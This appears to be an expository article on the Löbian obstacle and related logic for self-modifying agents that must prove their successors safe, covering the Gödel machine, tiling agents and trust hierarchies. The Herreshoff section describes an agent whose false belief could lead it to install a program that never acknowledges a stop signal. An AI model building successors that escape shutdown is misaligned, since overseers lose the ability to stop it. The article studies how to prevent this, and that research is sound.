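In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that the machine faces much tighter limits. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* models an agent with a fallback policy, which it follows by default. A verifier lets the agent do something else only if it receives a proof that the alternative is at least as good. In their terms, a Gödel machine is such an agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine.

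One of the two parts of Fallenstein and Soares's argument concerns a successor that is also a Gödel machine and uses the same theory A. To approve it by the natural argument, the machine would have to prove that whatever A proves beneficial really is beneficial. Löb's theorem prevents this, as it does for an agent that works in Peano arithmetic. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle. The machine could accept only successors with weaker theories, but they consider that undesirable.

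The other part applies even if the successor is a simple program that proves nothing. The machine must compare switching to that program with continuing its own search, which relies on A. If A is inconsistent, the search could find a proof of any target theorem and might install the best possible program. A cannot prove its own consistency, so the machine cannot rule this out. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it cannot prove any action strictly better than its fallback.

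Suppose 1,000 steps remain and the machine can earn at most 1 point per step. The present software earns 0.5 per step, and a candidate replacement would earn 0.9. Switching would then earn 900 points, while keeping the present software appears to earn 500. But if the searcher soon found a contradiction and used it to install a perfect program, keeping the present software could earn almost 1,000.

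However, the conclusion is too general. If the candidate earns the full point at every step, it is worth 1,000. Continuing earns 0.5 at the first step and at most 999 after that, for a total of at most 999.5 whatever the searcher does. The machine can prove this without assuming that A is consistent. *AI reflection problem* gives a similar example, in which the machine proves that it should always press a lever that yields the maximum reward. That machine then adopts the best strategy immediately and never upgrades its prover.

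A finite lifetime also weakens the objection in principle. Gödel's second theorem concerns proofs of contradictions, however long, but the machine only needs to prove what its searcher will do in the next 1,000 steps. If its inputs and hardware are predictable, writing out the computation gives a proof in A. In practice this helps little unless the machine can find a shorter proof, because writing out 1,000 steps takes at least 1,000 steps.

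Another reply in the forum thread is that the target theorem compares two designs, so the machine might only have to prove that the old and new versions accept the same proofs. Whether that is enough depends on the rewrite. Schmidhuber suggested that the benefit of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher may be easy to prove. Suppose the faster searcher keeps the same schedule and gives the time it saves to the solver. The new machine then accepts the same later rewrites at the same steps as the old one, and earns more in the meantime. If A leads it to make a bad rewrite, the old machine would have made it too. If the solver's extra work does not affect what happens afterwards, the machine can therefore prove a strict gain without trusting A.

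The argument fails if the faster searcher instead uses the saved time to find rewrites sooner. Adopting a rewrite sooner is better only if the rewrite is good, so the machine must again establish that what A proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares overstate their case, but they identify a serious problem for the most interesting kind of self-improvement, in which the machine gets better at finding improvements.

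One contributor to the thread proposes keeping the proof searcher fixed. An outer program searches for proofs that one ordinary program would score higher than another, and installs the better one as the inner program. Since the outer program compares only these programs and never evaluates its own future decisions, it can find many improvements without having to prove its own theory sound. The contributor acknowledges that the inner program acts on the world and might damage the hardware on which the outer one runs.

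### Attempts to build one

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011), in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, knew of no earlier full implementation of the Gödel machine. They found the original utility function awkward to program because it sums rewards over future time steps. They also objected that the target theorem mentions the switch bit but not the program it starts. Finally, they noted that the original paper does not explain how to store the environment model, the lifetime and the reward function in the machine's state.

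Their solution uses continuations, a device from programming languages that represents what a program will do next. The revised target theorem compares two continuations:

u[wait until t, then run *switchprog*] > u[run the scheduler]

The scheduler alternates between the solver and the searcher, so by running it the machine continues its current behavior. The revision also makes explicit that the machine must score both futures with its present utility function. If it used the function stored in the future state, it could raise its score by rewriting that function. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber consider it harmless to add a proof searcher to an existing solver, since a computer twice as fast makes up for the lost processing time. But they warn that a badly chosen utility function will lead the machine to a poor program.

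*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), a MIRI interview, describes Sleight, a platform for running a Gödel machine. Programs in Sleight can inspect and change their own code and working memory while they run. On an average desktop computer, a program has about 50 million opportunities per second to do so. A program can break itself but cannot crash the virtual machine that runs it.

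The proof side was less advanced. Steunebrink was still encoding the rules by which Sleight executes programs, which the machine needs as axioms, and named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. There seems to be no report of a complete Gödel machine that has proved a target theorem and rewritten itself.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a form of introspective self-improvement in language models is equivalent to the Gödel machine and inherits its optimality guarantee. In the Gödel machine, that guarantee covers only changes made after the machine proves the target theorem. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, relaxes the demand for proof and approximates the design with coding agents that edit their own code.

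## Agents that must prove their successors safe

The Gödel machine has to compare each rewrite with continuing to search for others, so it has to reason about its own theory even when the rewrite is a simple program. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied an agent that makes no such comparison. It has a goal and a harmless default, and it may do anything that it can prove will lead to one or the other. They call such agents tiling agents when each approves the construction of a highly similar agent with the same goal, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

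### Acting only on proof

Suppose the goal is that a motor lifts a crate and no motor command ever follows a stop signal, and the default is that the motor stays still. Both outcomes obey the stop rule. Safe(b) means that if the agent takes action b, the outcome is the goal or the default. The agent does b only after it has found a proof of Safe(b) in a theory T. If it finds no such proof for any action, it does nothing and the default results. These agents do not maximise utility, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes, so a slow lift counts the same as a quick one.

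Building a successor is also an action. Suppose the agent, now a parent, considers handing control to a successor that has the same goal, theory and rule but a better planner. The parent can reason as follows:

1. If the successor does nothing, the default results.
2. The successor does an action b only if it has found a proof of Safe(b) in T.
3. So if the successor does b, then T proves Safe(b).
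4. If T proves Safe(b), then Safe(b) is true.
5. So whatever the successor does, the outcome is the goal or the default.

The parent can establish steps 1 to 3 by reading the successor's code. Step 4 infers that a statement is true because the successor proved it, and nothing in the code justifies that. This inference is an instance of the soundness schema for T, and the parent needs such an instance for every action the successor might take.

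The designer takes the same step when switching on the first agent. The agent acts only on proofs, and the designer believes that what T proves is true, so the designer expects the agent to be safe. Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to be able to justify a successor by the same argument. But the designer is free to believe that T is sound, while the agent may act only on what T proves.

### Why the parent cannot check each choice

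If the successor hands over a finished proof of Safe(b), the parent can prove Safe(b) too by checking it. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, distinguishes accepting one such judgement from the harder task of affirming every judgement another agent might make. Weaver suggests staying with the easier task by letting the successor prove theorems but not act. This works, but the successor is only an assistant, and the parent's own way of making decisions never changes.

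Checking every possible choice in advance soon becomes impractical. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, gives a more basic reason why an agent can't check a smarter successor this way, called the Vingean principle. An agent that could predict the successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so a less intelligent agent has to reason about those actions in general terms.

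Yudkowsky and Herreshoff build this principle into the model by letting the parent mention the successor's actions only in statements of the form "for every action b". The parent may verify that the successor's code sends a motor command only after a proof has passed its check, but it is not allowed to work out which command the successor will send. Similarly, programmers can prove that a chess program makes only legal moves without being able to predict any of them.

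### Löb's theorem line by line

Löb's theorem determines when T can supply step 4. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The derivation uses three facts about provability, which hold for Peano arithmetic and for any stronger theory whose axioms a computer can recognise:

- Necessitation: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because T can reproduce the check of the proof.
- Distribution: T proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ.
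- Iteration: T proves that if □φ, then □□φ.

It also uses a self-referring sentence. For any φ, Gödel's method of coding yields a sentence L for which T proves that L holds if and only if □L → φ. In effect, L means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | Definition of L |
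| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | Necessitation, line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Distribution, line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Distribution, line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Iteration |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | Assumption |
| 8 | □L → φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Line 8 and the definition of L |
| 10 | □L | Necessitation, line 9 |
| 11 | φ | Lines 8 and 10 |

So if T proves "if φ is provable, then φ", T also proves φ. Line 7 is the only assumption, and it has the same form as the parent's step 4.

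An article in Inference notes that the argument has the same structure as Curry's paradox, which uses "true" where Löb's proof uses "provable". An example is the sentence "if this sentence is true, then the moon is made of cheese". Line 7 then becomes "if φ is true, then φ", which seems undeniable, and the argument appears to prove that the moon is made of cheese. The paradox does not arise in arithmetic because T does not prove the original line 7 for every φ.

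The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy satisfy the same three conditions. Those logics also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, or at least that it never believes a contradiction. If they allow sentences like L, either assumption makes them inconsistent, so the paper proposes two replacements.

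### The Löbian obstacle

By Löb's theorem, with Safe(b) in place of φ, the parent can prove step 4 for an action b only if T already proves Safe(b). This limit is called the Löbian obstacle. To prove step 4 for every action the successor could take, the parent would have to prove that each one is safe, including turning the motor after a stop signal. The successor's rule of acting only on proofs would then make it no safer.

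Even an obviously bad action causes a problem for the parent's proof. Let b be turning the motor after a stop signal, and suppose that T refutes Safe(b). The parent only needs to show that the successor will never find a proof of Safe(b). But such a proof would make T inconsistent, and an inconsistent T would prove every statement, including Safe(b). "T does not prove Safe(b)" is therefore equivalent to "T is consistent", which T cannot prove if it is consistent.

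The same thing happens in Fallenstein and Soares's model of an agent with a fallback policy. To approve a successor of the same kind, the agent needs two facts about the world: that its action installs the successor, and that the successor's fallback is at least as good as the agent's own. Fallenstein and Soares assume that the agent can prove both. But it still needs step 4, and to get that step for every action, it would have to prove that the successor's fallback is the worst of all possible policies.

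Adding the missing statements to T as axioms does not help. A designer can use self-reference to write a T that contains its own soundness schema, but by Gödel's second theorem this T is inconsistent, so an agent that used it could prove any action safe.

*A simple model of the loebstacle* describes a toy model with a sequence of agents that all use Peano arithmetic and can each continue, quit or explode. Each agent searches through action-utility pairs, starting with the highest utility, and takes the first action it can prove will yield at least the paired utility. Ideally they would all continue forever, but the search order matters because an agent can fail to trust a successor that considers exploding first.

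The obstacle blocks one argument for approving a successor, but some rules allow other arguments. For the stop rule, the parent can approve all its descendants without step 4 if each one keeps the wrapper that discards motor commands after a stop signal and installs only programs with the same wrapper. However, no descendant can then improve the wrapper. An agent that may replace every part of itself, based on any proof it finds, needs the argument that Löb's theorem blocks. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) tries to avoid this obstacle by having the agent prove that safety proofs will exist later, instead of proving safety directly.

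*Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* raises a broader objection. An agent that acts on proofs in T must already believe that T is sound, or it would have no reason to act on them. Löb's theorem does not forbid this belief, because the agent holds it outside T. The belief covers proofs from any source, including a successor.

This is right about a proof the agent already has. But to approve a successor, the agent must use the belief as a premise in an argument about proofs that nobody has written yet. Its decision rule must therefore accept conclusions drawn from T together with the soundness of T, which is a stronger theory than T. If the successor is to approve its own successor in the same way, it also needs the stronger theory, and the first agent must then assume the soundness of that theory too.

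### Descending trust

The parent can avoid the obstacle by using a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus a soundness schema, which contains, for each formula φ(x), the axiom "for every number x, if T₀ proves φ(x), then φ(x)". T₂ is T₁ plus the soundness schema for T₁, and T₃ is T₂ plus the soundness schema for T₂. If Peano arithmetic is sound, so are all these theories.

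Suppose the first agent, A₃, works in T₃. The line of descent goes as follows:

- A₃ considers a successor A₂ that acts on proofs in T₂. Step 4 becomes "if T₂ proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)", which follows from an axiom of T₃. A₃ can therefore prove that building A₂ is safe.
- A₂ can approve a successor A₁ that acts on proofs in T₁, because T₂ contains the soundness schema for T₁.
- A₁ can approve a successor A₀ that acts on proofs in T₀.
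- A₀ has no soundness schema. It can still act, and it can install a fixed program that has a direct safety proof, but it cannot use this argument to approve another agent that relies on T₀.

Three soundness schemas thus justify three generations of successors, and n schemas justify n. A₃ does not need to foresee A₁ or A₀, because A₂ builds A₁ only after proving in T₂ that this is safe, and the axioms of T₃ cover every proof in T₂.

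Fallenstein and Soares describe the same arrangement with ZFC as T₀. They find it unsatisfactory that an agent that starts with T₇ can rewrite itself only seven times. But the starting level can be much higher. A short program can generate the axioms of Tₙ for n = 10¹⁸, and an agent that replaced itself once a second for the present age of the universe would use fewer than half of those levels.

Each replacement uses up one level of trust, however many the agent starts with. Even a successor that differs from its parent only in having a faster input routine must give up a soundness schema. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, leaving the code unchanged also counts as choosing a successor, so an agent that relied on descending trust would lose a level merely by continuing to run.

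### Infinite ordinals and finite chains

A designer might hope to avoid running out of levels by starting at an infinite one. The ordinals extend the counting numbers with ω, which comes after all of them, then ω+1, ω+2 and eventually ω+ω. The theory T_ω is the union of all the theories Tₙ and proves the soundness schema for each of them, so an agent that works in T_ω can approve a successor that works in any Tₙ.

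The successor's level must still be a particular finite number. If the agent chooses a million, a million further generations can follow. The agent cannot leave the choice to the successor, because that would require trusting all the theories Tₙ at once. Any proof in T_ω uses only finitely many axioms, so it is also a proof in some Tₙ. Trusting every Tₙ would therefore mean trusting T_ω, the agent's own theory.

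Starting at a higher ordinal postpones the choice of a finite level. From ω+2, a line of agents can go to ω+1 and then to ω, but the next step is to a finite level. From ω+ω, the first step might be to ω+50, which allows 50 more steps before the line reaches ω and someone has to pick another finite number. Every such line ends, because no infinite sequence of ordinals decreases at every step, but its length may not be fixed at the start.

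### What mathematical strength the successors lose

Each successor in such a line can prove strictly less than its parent. Suppose a parent's theory contains the full soundness schema for its successor's theory. Whenever the successor's theory proves φ, the parent's theory can verify the proof and conclude φ from the schema. The parent's theory therefore proves everything the successor's theory does. It also proves that the successor's theory is consistent, which the successor's theory cannot prove. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes the sequence this way, with each agent's theorems a proper subset of the previous agent's.

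Goodstein's theorem, which says that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, is provable in T₁ but not in T₀. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. Rewriting that term in powers of 3, replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the one after, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and the number of steps to reach 0 has more than 100 million digits.

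For each starting number, Peano arithmetic proves that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0. It also proves that it has such a proof for every starting number. But it cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, because that would require the step from "provable for every x" to "true for every x". T₁ has an axiom for this step, so it proves Goodstein's theorem.

Suppose a shutdown routine follows a Goodstein sequence from a number the operator enters, and cuts the power when the sequence reaches 0. A₁ can prove that the routine finishes for every number. A₀ can prove this for each number individually, but it cannot prove the general statement, so it could not approve the routine, even though its parent could.

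The losses include safety claims, such as the claim that a correct proof checker for T₀ never accepts a proof of 0 = 1. These losses matter mainly when an agent must approve components that act on proofs, as every parent in a line of tiling agents does.

### What a solution would have to achieve

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want more from a solution than a way past Löb's theorem. Their requirements are roughly these:

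- Tiling: an agent can approve successors very similar to itself, with the same goal, and they can do the same in turn.
- No steady loss of trust: the theories that the agents rely on never fall below a fixed strength, however many generations pass.
- The Vingean principle: the parent does not need to know exactly what the successor will do.
- Naturalism: the agent treats itself and its successors as ordinary parts of the world.

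Because of the naturalistic requirement, the model treats self-modification as a kind of construction. An agent that wants a road might give itself stronger arms to lift the paving stones. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff view this as building a creature with similar goals and stronger arms, then replacing oneself with it. One criterion can then cover modifying oneself, building an assistant and building a machine.

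Descending trust is compatible with the Vingean principle and with naturalism, since A₃ reasons only in general terms and treats A₂ like anything else it might build. It fails the other two requirements because the theories get weaker with each successor and the sequence of successors ends.

A later project description, *seeking collaborators*, defines tiling more broadly. A set of properties tiles if, when both an agent and its successor have them, any self-modification is sure to preserve them. This definition does not mention proofs, so it also applies to agents that reason in other ways.

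### Whether real agents would act on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not expect the obstacle to stop anyone from building AI. Yudkowsky describes the paper's agents as very far from a realistic system, but defends studying them with a comparison to chess. Knowing how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfect chess is a long way from building Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997. But someone who could not describe the unlimited machine would be too confused about chess to build a limited one.

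MIRI likewise doubts that real agents will base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, and uses proofs because they were the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares add that logic is much better suited to source code than to the physical world, and they expect self-improving systems to use logic when they need very high confidence in a successor's code. They also expect similar problems in systems without proofs, because one design that replaced proofs with probabilities ran into a related paradox.

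The argument for requiring very high confidence in each self-modification is that the risk accumulates. If each of a million modifications has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. Testing on samples can hardly reduce the risk per change much below one in a million. Yudkowsky argues that proofs avoid this accumulation because, if the axioms are true, every conclusion proved from them is true, however many there are.

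*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that agents must assume probabilities for what they will observe and for how reliable their memory is. It argues that because these assumptions are arbitrary, proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. The objection is strong for claims such as "this action will lift the crate", which depend on cables and floors, but weaker for claims such as "no line of this program resets the flag", which depend only on the program's text. Even a perfect proof about the text does not protect the motor if a memory fault flips the flag, though, and the chance of such a fault grows over a long run.

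Researchers still propose designs of this kind. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* argues that progress in program verification and large language models makes it worth requiring proofs for a system's changes to itself. If the checker is fixed and each change is proved directly, such a system does not need to prove its own theory sound. The Löbian obstacle arises when a change replaces the checker with a new program that will accept later changes based on proofs in the same theory.

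## Logics that let an agent trust successors as strong as itself

The Löbian obstacle leaves an agent with too little trust in its successors. A designer can increase that trust but must limit it, because an agent that trusts its future self too much may put off its task forever.

### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares present the second fault in their suggester-verifier architecture, a model of an agent with a fallback policy and a verifier. The suggester is an intelligent component that nobody has to trust. It may propose an action other than the default, with a proof in a theory T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the proposed action if the verifier accepts the proof, and otherwise takes the default.

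The agent needs only a definition of expected utility in the language of T and never has to calculate its value. If T proves only true sentences, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however bad the suggester is.

Suppose the agent's only goal is to press a button at some time, no matter when. The default is to press it now, which is worth 1. The alternative is to wait, which leaves the code unchanged and puts the agent in the same situation one step later. Waiting is therefore worth whatever the agent's next choice is worth. If T contains its own soundness schema, the suggester can submit the following proof:

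1. At the next step, the agent will either press or wait.
2. If it presses, the outcome is worth 1.
3. If it waits, the verifier will have accepted a proof in T that waiting is then at least as good as pressing.
4. Whatever T proves is true, so waiting will then be worth at least 1.
5. So waiting now is worth at least 1.

The verifier accepts the proof and the agent waits. The same thing happens at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

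A theory with its own soundness schema is inconsistent, but the proof of the false conclusion does not use that inconsistency. It requires only that the agent trust its later reasoning enough. Fallenstein and Soares report that versions of the proof exposed problems in two attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle, including the probabilistic design by Paul Christiano and colleagues. A forum thread, *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, raises the problem for reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device.

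If T is ZFC, the Löbian obstacle blocks step 4, so the suggester has no proof to submit and the agent presses the button. A repair must therefore allow step 4 for safe successors but not for endless delay.

One contributor to the thread doubts this test is fair, because so many ways of reasoning fail on infinite decision problems and such problems seem unlikely to arise. A deadline removes the paradox, since an agent with a sound theory cannot prove at the last permitted step that waiting is harmless. But some ordinary requirements have no deadline, such as "the program eventually acknowledges every stop signal".

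### Herreshoff's infinite descent

The paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that described the Löbian obstacle also contains two repairs. Herreshoff's repair makes trust conditional on a statement that Peano arithmetic can prove for each particular number but not for all numbers. Let ψ(n) mean "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC". If ZFC is consistent, Peano arithmetic proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on by calculation, but it does not prove "ψ(n) for every n", which means that ZFC is consistent.

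For each n, let Tₙ be Peano arithmetic with an extra axiom for each formula φ(x):

if ψ(n), then for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

An agent that works in Tₙ first proves ψ(n). It then has the full soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁ and can approve a successor that works in Tₙ₊₁. The indices go up instead of down, so the line of successors never runs out. The definition is circular because each theory refers to the next, but Stiennon's *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits it.

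The proof that these theories are consistent starts by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest number n that codes a contradiction in ZFC. Since ψ(n) is false, the extra axioms of Tₙ hold trivially, so Tₙ is just Peano arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ is Peano arithmetic with a soundness schema for Peano arithmetic, and so on up to T₀. These theories again form a finite chain of descending trust, and ZFC proves that every theory in the chain is consistent. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent".

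If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove this, and by the previous result it would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, and a consistent theory of this kind proves no false Π1 sentence, so T₁ is consistent. The same argument applies to T₂ and every later theory.

But every theory in the sequence proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Let Y be this statement, and suppose that Peano arithmetic proves Y. Each Tₙ contains Peano arithmetic, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves that ZFC is inconsistent. The proof in Tₙ then has two cases. If ψ(n) is true, what Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, so ZFC is inconsistent. If ψ(n) is false, n codes a contradiction, so ZFC is inconsistent. Peano arithmetic can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if Y is provable, then Y". By Löb's theorem it proves Y, so Y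 is true.

Because of this false belief, an agent in Herreshoff's line might install a program that never acknowledges a stop signal. If a program acknowledges the signal only after it finds a contradiction in ZFC, the agent can prove that the program eventually acknowledges it, but no acknowledgement will ever come. Consistency is still enough to make the agent's safety proofs reliable, because safety claims are Π1 sentences. An agent whose only requirement is the stop rule could therefore use this repair.

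Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, give almost the same construction and credit the technique to the logician Albert Visser.

### Fallenstein's parameter κ

Fallenstein devised the paper's other repair, in which all the agents share one theory. Add to Peano arithmetic a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number, and call the result Tκ. For each formula φ(κ), which may also mention an action, Tκ has this axiom:

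if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The agent takes an action only after it has proved in Tκ that the action leads to no violation for κ steps. Suppose it considers a successor with the same theory and rule, and can prove that the one-step handover is harmless. If κ is 0, there is nothing more to show. Otherwise, the successor will act only on a proof in Tκ that its action is safe for κ steps. By the axiom, that action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the handover step makes κ steps, so the agent can approve the successor.

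Tκ is consistent because its theorems are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially, so every theorem of Tκ is true. If κ is 1, the new axioms mean that the theorems of Tκ are true for κ = 0, which was just shown, so the theorems are also true for κ = 1. By induction, the same holds for every larger number.

When φ is "0 = 1", the axiom yields "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent". This does not conflict with Gödel's second theorem, because Tκ cannot prove that κ > 0.

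That is also the main drawback. People outside the system know that the proofs hold for every κ, so they can conclude that the agent is safe for a million steps or forever, but the agent itself cannot conclude from "safe for κ steps" that it is safe for even one step.

The repair passes the button test because an agent that must prove "I press the button within κ steps" cannot justify waiting, since κ might be 0. But it also cannot justify walking to the button. Weaver calls Herreshoff's and Fallenstein's constructions clever but finds that both have a nonstandard flavor.

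### Sound theories that support trust in safety proofs

For many safety properties, the agent does not need to trust everything that its successor proves. It only needs to know that the successor's safety proofs have true conclusions. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes joint work with Christiano at a 2013 workshop that achieves this without a false belief. With the same ψ(n) as before, Tₙ is now Peano arithmetic with a single extra axiom:

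if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

As before, Tₙ proves ψ(n) by calculation and concludes that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The earlier consistency proof also works here, with statements of consistency replacing the soundness schemas. But these theories are also sound, because each adds to Peano arithmetic only the true claim that the next theory is consistent if ψ(n) holds.

Herreshoff's theories led to the false belief because each one implied that if the next one proved that some number codes a contradiction in ZFC, then some number does. That sentence has the form "some number passes this test", and the new axiom does not justify accepting a sentence of this form merely because Tₙ₊₁ proves it, so the argument through Löb's theorem fails at that step.

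For Π1 sentences, however, consistency is enough to justify the agent's trust. Let Safe(b) be the statement "for every t, if the agent takes action b, no motor command follows a stop signal up to time t". If the world is computable and only a bounded amount of computation can happen before time t, a computer can check each t by simulation, so Safe(b) is a Π1 sentence. It covers all later generations because the simulation includes every program that the agent and its successors have installed by time t. Fallenstein's example, "do not destroy the world", has the same form.

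Suppose agent A₀ works in T₀ and considers building A₁, which works in T₁ and acts only on proofs of Safe(b). A₀ can reason as follows:

1. T₁ is consistent, because 0 does not code a contradiction in ZFC.
2. If Safe(b) were false, T₁ could refute it by calculation, so a consistent T₁ proves Safe(b) only if it is true.
3. So whatever A₁ does will be safe.

This argument covers every action b at once, so A₀ need not predict what A₁ will do. A₁ can approve an agent A₂ that works in T₂, A₂ can approve A₃, and so on. An unlimited series of rewrites can thus preserve a safety property, even though every agent in the series acts only on proofs in a sound theory.

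The sequence is computable by a short program that takes a number n and prints the axioms of Tₙ, using the standard technique that lets a program refer to its own code. The arithmetic each agent must do also stays small. An agent that replaced itself once a second for as long as the universe has existed would reach an n with 59 binary digits, far too few to encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC.

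A designer who doubts ZFC can still use the sequence. If some number n coded a contradiction, the line would stop at Aₙ, which could not approve a successor by this argument. The theories before it would be Peano arithmetic with finitely many layers of consistency statements. Fallenstein also gives a version in which ψ(n) is about T₀ instead of ZFC. To accept that version, a designer only needs to believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, that it remains consistent with the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent", and so on through the finite layers.

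#### What the line keeps and loses

Each theory proves slightly less than the one before. Tₙ proves every theorem of Tₙ₊₁, because the extra axiom of Tₙ₊₁ is itself a Π1 sentence. Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove. But every theory in the sequence is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic. Fallenstein also considers the theories' proof-theoretic ordinals, a standard measure of strength. These never increase along the sequence, and ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever, so they stay the same from some generation on.

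However, none of these theories proves Goodstein's theorem. The lengths of Goodstein sequences outgrow every function that Peano arithmetic can prove has a value for every input, and adding true Π1 sentences does not let it prove this for any faster-growing function. So no agent in the line can approve the shutdown routine that waits for a Goodstein sequence to reach 0. A designer who needs such proofs can start from ZFC instead and make ψ(n) about a still stronger theory.

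Π1 trust also covers some comparisons of reward. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The claim "this rewrite earns at least as much as the fallback" compares two infinite sums. After three steps, the remaining weights add up to only 1/8. If the rewrite has earned 0.3 by then and the fallback 0.5, the rewrite can reach at most 0.425, so the claim is false. Every false claim of this kind can be refuted after finitely many steps, so the claim is a Π1 sentence if the rewards and weights are computable rational numbers. Fallenstein and Soares use this to let a suggester-verifier agent justify an indefinite series of rewrites.

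Discounting also removes the reason to delay pressing the button. If a press is worth the weight of the step at which it happens, pressing now is worth 1/2 and pressing later is worth at most 1/4. Without discounting, "the agent eventually presses the button" is not a Π1 sentence, so the suggester cannot use this kind of trust to prove that waiting is as good as pressing, and the agent still presses at once.

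### How the sequence fits the limits on consistency proofs

Gödel's second theorem rules out a circle in which T₀ proves T₁ consistent, T₁ proves T₂ consistent, and T₂ proves T₀ consistent, because T₀ could combine the proofs into a proof of its own consistency. Łełyk and Walsh explain that the theorem does not rule out an infinite sequence in which each theory proves the next one consistent. Haim Gaifman asked whether such a sequence could be computable, and Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that it could, even with sound theories. They also showed that if a computable sequence consists of consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent.

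The limit follows from Gödel's second theorem. Let D be the claim that there is a computable sequence of extensions of Peano arithmetic with three properties: the first theory is consistent, each theory proves that the next is consistent, and Peano arithmetic proves that every theory in the sequence does so. Suppose D is true, and call the theories T₀, T₁, and so on. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, and it also proves everything Peano arithmetic proves about the sequence. So T₀ proves D, with T₁ as the new starting point. Since T₀ is consistent and extends Peano arithmetic, Peano arithmetic with D as an axiom is also consistent. This argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic with D as an axiom, so that theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it is therefore inconsistent, so D is false.

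Fallenstein's sequence stays within this limit because Peano arithmetic can prove ψ(n) only for one n at a time. Proving it for all n would require proving that ZFC is consistent. Similarly, A₀ can prove that none of its descendants will break the stop rule, but it has no general proof that every descendant will be able to approve a successor. The line of successors might therefore halt, which would violate a liveness property but not the stop rule.

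#### Trust in liveness proofs

Logicians have since found that trust can extend beyond Π1 sentences. A theory is 1-consistent if it is consistent with every true Π1 sentence. Equivalently, it proves no false Π2 sentmences, where a Π2 sentence has the form of "every request is eventually met". *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) states that there is a computable sequence of 1-consistent theories in which each theory proves that the next is 1-consistent. In principle, then, each agent in an unlimited line could also trust its successor's proofs of many liveness properties.

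The button test shows how such a line avoids procrastination. Suppose each agent presses the button unless it can prove within a time limit that a later agent will press it. If every agent found a proof, none would press the button, and all the proofs would have false conclusions. A 1-consistent theory cannot prove such a falsehood, so some agent must run out of time and press the button. No published agent design seems to be based on these sequences.

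The next level is 2-consistency, which means consistency with every true Π2 sentence. Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh proved that no computable sequence of 2-consistent theories has each theory proving the next 2-consistent. The proof resembles the one about D, but it does not require a general proof in Peano arithmetic. The claim that every theory in the sequence proves the next one 2-consistent is a Π2 sentence, because it says that for every n there is a proof. If that sentence is true, a 2-consistent T₀ is consistent with it, which is enough to complete the argument.

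Sound theories that each had the full soundness schema for the next would form such a sequence, so Herreshoff's theories had to contain a false statement. Łełyk and Walsh construct sequences beyond this limit, but no program can list their axioms, so an agent could not use them.

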